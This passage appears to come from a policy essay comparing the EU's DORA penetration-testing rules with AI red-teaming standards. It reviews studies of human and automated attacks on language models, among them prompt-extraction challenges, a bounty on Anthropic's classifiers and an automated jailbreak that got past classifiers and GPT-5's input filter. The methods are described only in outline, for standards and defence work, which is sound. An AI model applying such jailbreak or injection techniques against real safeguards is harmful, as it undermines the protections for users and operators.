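The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires firms selected by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. A specialist provider first investigates who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the exercise, so the exercise also tests whether security staff notice the attack. Afterwards, the testers and security staff review the events together.

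DORA requires testers to be highly suitable and reputable, with expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct, and they must carry professional indemnity insurance. The European Commission's detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, require an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with at least two years each. The active attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

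Under the same rules, the largest banks, those the European Central Bank classes as significant, must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must use external testers for every third test. The provider that investigates likely attackers must always be external.

DORA shows that a rule can specify a minimum number of testers, their experience and the duration of the test. If all three testers worked full time, twelve weeks would come to 36 person-weeks, although the rules don't require full-time work. The contrast with the AI documents is stark:

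| Document | Testers | Number | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Independent, as a recommendation | None | "Relevant", without a level | None |
| TR 104 128 | Outside professionals or volunteers, as examples | None | Accreditation in some examples | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, reported draft | People of varied backgrounds | A group | No level | Not settled |
| OWASP's quick-start procedure | AI engineers, security experts and others | None | Professions | None |
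| OWASP's vendor criteria | People who verify severe findings | None reported | Evidence of good work | None reported |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Public, experts, both, or people with AI | None | Expertise, without a level | None |
| DORA and its detailed rules | Mostly external professionals | At least three | Five years for the manager, two for the others | At least twelve weeks |

Copying DORA's numbers into an AI standard would be a mistake. DORA sets twelve weeks partly because intruders in a live network have to move slowly to avoid detection, whereas a tester with a copy of the email assistant can send thousands of messages in a night. The law applies to a limited number of financial firms whose supervisors oversee each test, but EN 304 223 also has to work for small developers. A company that updates its assistant every month would release two or three new versions during a twelve-week test.

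The experience requirements don't fit AI testing well either. Five years of breaking into corporate networks prepare a tester well for attacking a bank, but the rules don't ask for any experience with language models. The requirements work as a proxy for skill in an established profession. AI testing is a much younger profession, and some of the most effective attackers may never have been formally employed in it.

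### Comparisons of people and programs

The largest data set on this comes from Crucible, a website run by the company Dreadnode where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret text. Users could type into a chat window or write a program, for which Crucible supplied sample code.

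Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users who took on a challenge eventually solved it 49% of the time. That rate was 69.5% when they used any automation and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Users with automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, and on two challenges nobody succeeded without it.

Of the 347 cases in the "automated" group, 187 also included manual work. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the 160 that used only automation. A person chose or wrote the program in every case, so the study compares people who used programs with people who didn't.

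The study can't show that automation caused the difference. Users chose whether to write a program, and those able to do so may have been better attackers anyway. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier and asked two language models to judge the less obvious cases. Someone who typed five messages and gave up would count as a manual failure. Persistent users were more likely both to succeed and to end up in the automated group, so part of the advantage may reflect how hard they tried.

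Mulla and colleagues warn of another bias, which is that automation appears more often on hard challenges because users have little reason to automate easy ones. On the most popular challenge, with 831 users, manual attackers did slightly better than automated ones (33% to 27%), but only about 2% of users had tried automation.

The speed comparison is too inconsistent to rely on. The paper reports that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster, but its medians of 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated ones give a ratio of 7.7. It also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that its results show no one solved manually. The reported average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right for all 868 sessions, because that would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data set.

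One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped, while a person solved a challenge on the twelfth attempt by making an unusual request and building on the model's replies. The researchers conclude that people should devise the strategy and use programs to explore its variations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favours combining automation with human oversight, partly because manual red teaming needs so much skilled labour.

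Other evidence favours people more strongly. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together outperformed an automated search. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger contest, in which members of the public attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. Every agent broke its rules at least once. Crowds are good at finding an attack that works, but measuring a particular product this way would be expensive, because most attempts fail and nobody controls how they are distributed.

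Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, pose a similar problem. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months and none succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels, and at least one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If testing had ended with the prototype, the failed attacks could have been mistaken for proof that the general method worked.

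*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack has since broken the same kind of safeguard. The attack developed universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, learning from each query only whether the classifier had flagged it. It also got past the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from a jailbreak written by a person. It triggered many flags, so a company that monitors accounts might catch such an attacker early. The bounty hunters worked under different conditions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the attack shows that automated methods can also beat the strongest filters.

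The usual division of labour therefore needs some updating. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes people finding new kinds of attack and programs trying variations. Its examples of attacks that are difficult for automated systems alone include planting malicious content in a tool that scans emails for an AI agent, which is almost identical to the fake invoice attack. AutoDojo has since automated attacks of that kind on agents with considerable success, so a bank that relied on the older advice might wrongly leave its email tests entirely to people.

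Human expertise is still important in developing automated attacks. The institute's researchers had to invent the method before the program could run it. That method could produce many jailbreaks, so it is probably worth more than a single clever email. A comparison that credits all of those jailbreaks to automation leaves out the researchers' contribution.

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign skilled testers to work with or without programs, give both groups equal time and access, and use graders who don't know which group produced each attack. It would also need a third group of programs with no human steering. Until someone runs such an experiment on current models, the evidence supports using both human and automated testers but doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between them.

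### Requiring people or requiring skill

A rule that requires human testers can serve several purposes. People may think of attacks that programs miss, recognise harm that an automated judge would overlook, and take responsibility if a test damages a real system. Better attack programs mainly weaken the case for using people to find attacks. Someone must still decide what the bank should worry about and when to stop testing.

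Even now, a human-only test could mislead the bank, since fraudsters can use attack programs too. Mulla and colleagues warn that defensive testing limited to manual prompt injection may miss critical vulnerabilities. A rule that merely requires a person to take part is too lax, because the contractor with the scanner satisfies it. As programs improve, a laboratory could also end up employing people to make worse attacks than its software already makes, just to comply.

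SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft research highlights the need for human expertise in AI red teaming* (2025) shows why some caution about automated testing is still sensible. Microsoft's red team concluded that human expertise is needed after testing 100 generative AI products. But expertise is a narrower requirement than human presence, and a standard could directly require a demonstrated level of attacking skill.

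The reference assistant suggested earlier for comparing laboratories could also be used to qualify testers. An applicant, which can be a person, a team, a program or any combination, would get a fixed time and number of queries to find weaknesses planted in the assistant. Applicants that find enough of them could test real products at that level. If they later change their team, software or underlying model, they would have to take the trial again, because replacing the language model that writes the attacks could change their skill as much as replacing half the staff.

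The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose it contains ten equally difficult, independent weaknesses and applicants need to find at least seven to pass. A weak applicant with a 50% chance of finding each one would pass 17% of the time, and a strong one with an 80% chance would fail 12% of the time. With 40 weaknesses and a pass mark of 28, the weak applicant would pass less than 1% of the time and the strong one would fail about 4% of the time. Real weaknesses vary in difficulty and finding one often leads to another, so the organisers would probably need more than 40.

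Skill trials have problems too. Laboratories would prepare for the weaknesses they expected, and the organisers would have to keep replacing the planted weaknesses to stop the answers from leaking. An applicant could be good at hijacking email assistants and bad at attacking image classifiers, so one trial couldn't cover every product. A planted weakness may also be easier to find than an unknown one. Trials also cost money to run, while an assessor can check a tester's certificate and employment history in a few minutes. That convenience is probably the best practical argument for DORA's approach.

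The trial also doesn't measure knowledge of the bank's business. An applicant could find all 40 weaknesses without realising that a changed account number would do far more damage than a leaked newsletter. The standard could therefore require demonstrated skill for the attacks and separately require a named person who knows the business to set the goals and review a sample of the results, including some that the program marked as failures.

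Until such a trial exists, the bank can ask for evidence in the contract. The testers could show that they have recently broken similar products, under stated limits, with attacks they didn't copy from a public collection. If they rely on a program, they could run it in front of the bank's staff against an older version of the assistant that has a known flaw. Testers that can't find the flaw, whether human or automated, shouldn't certify the new version.
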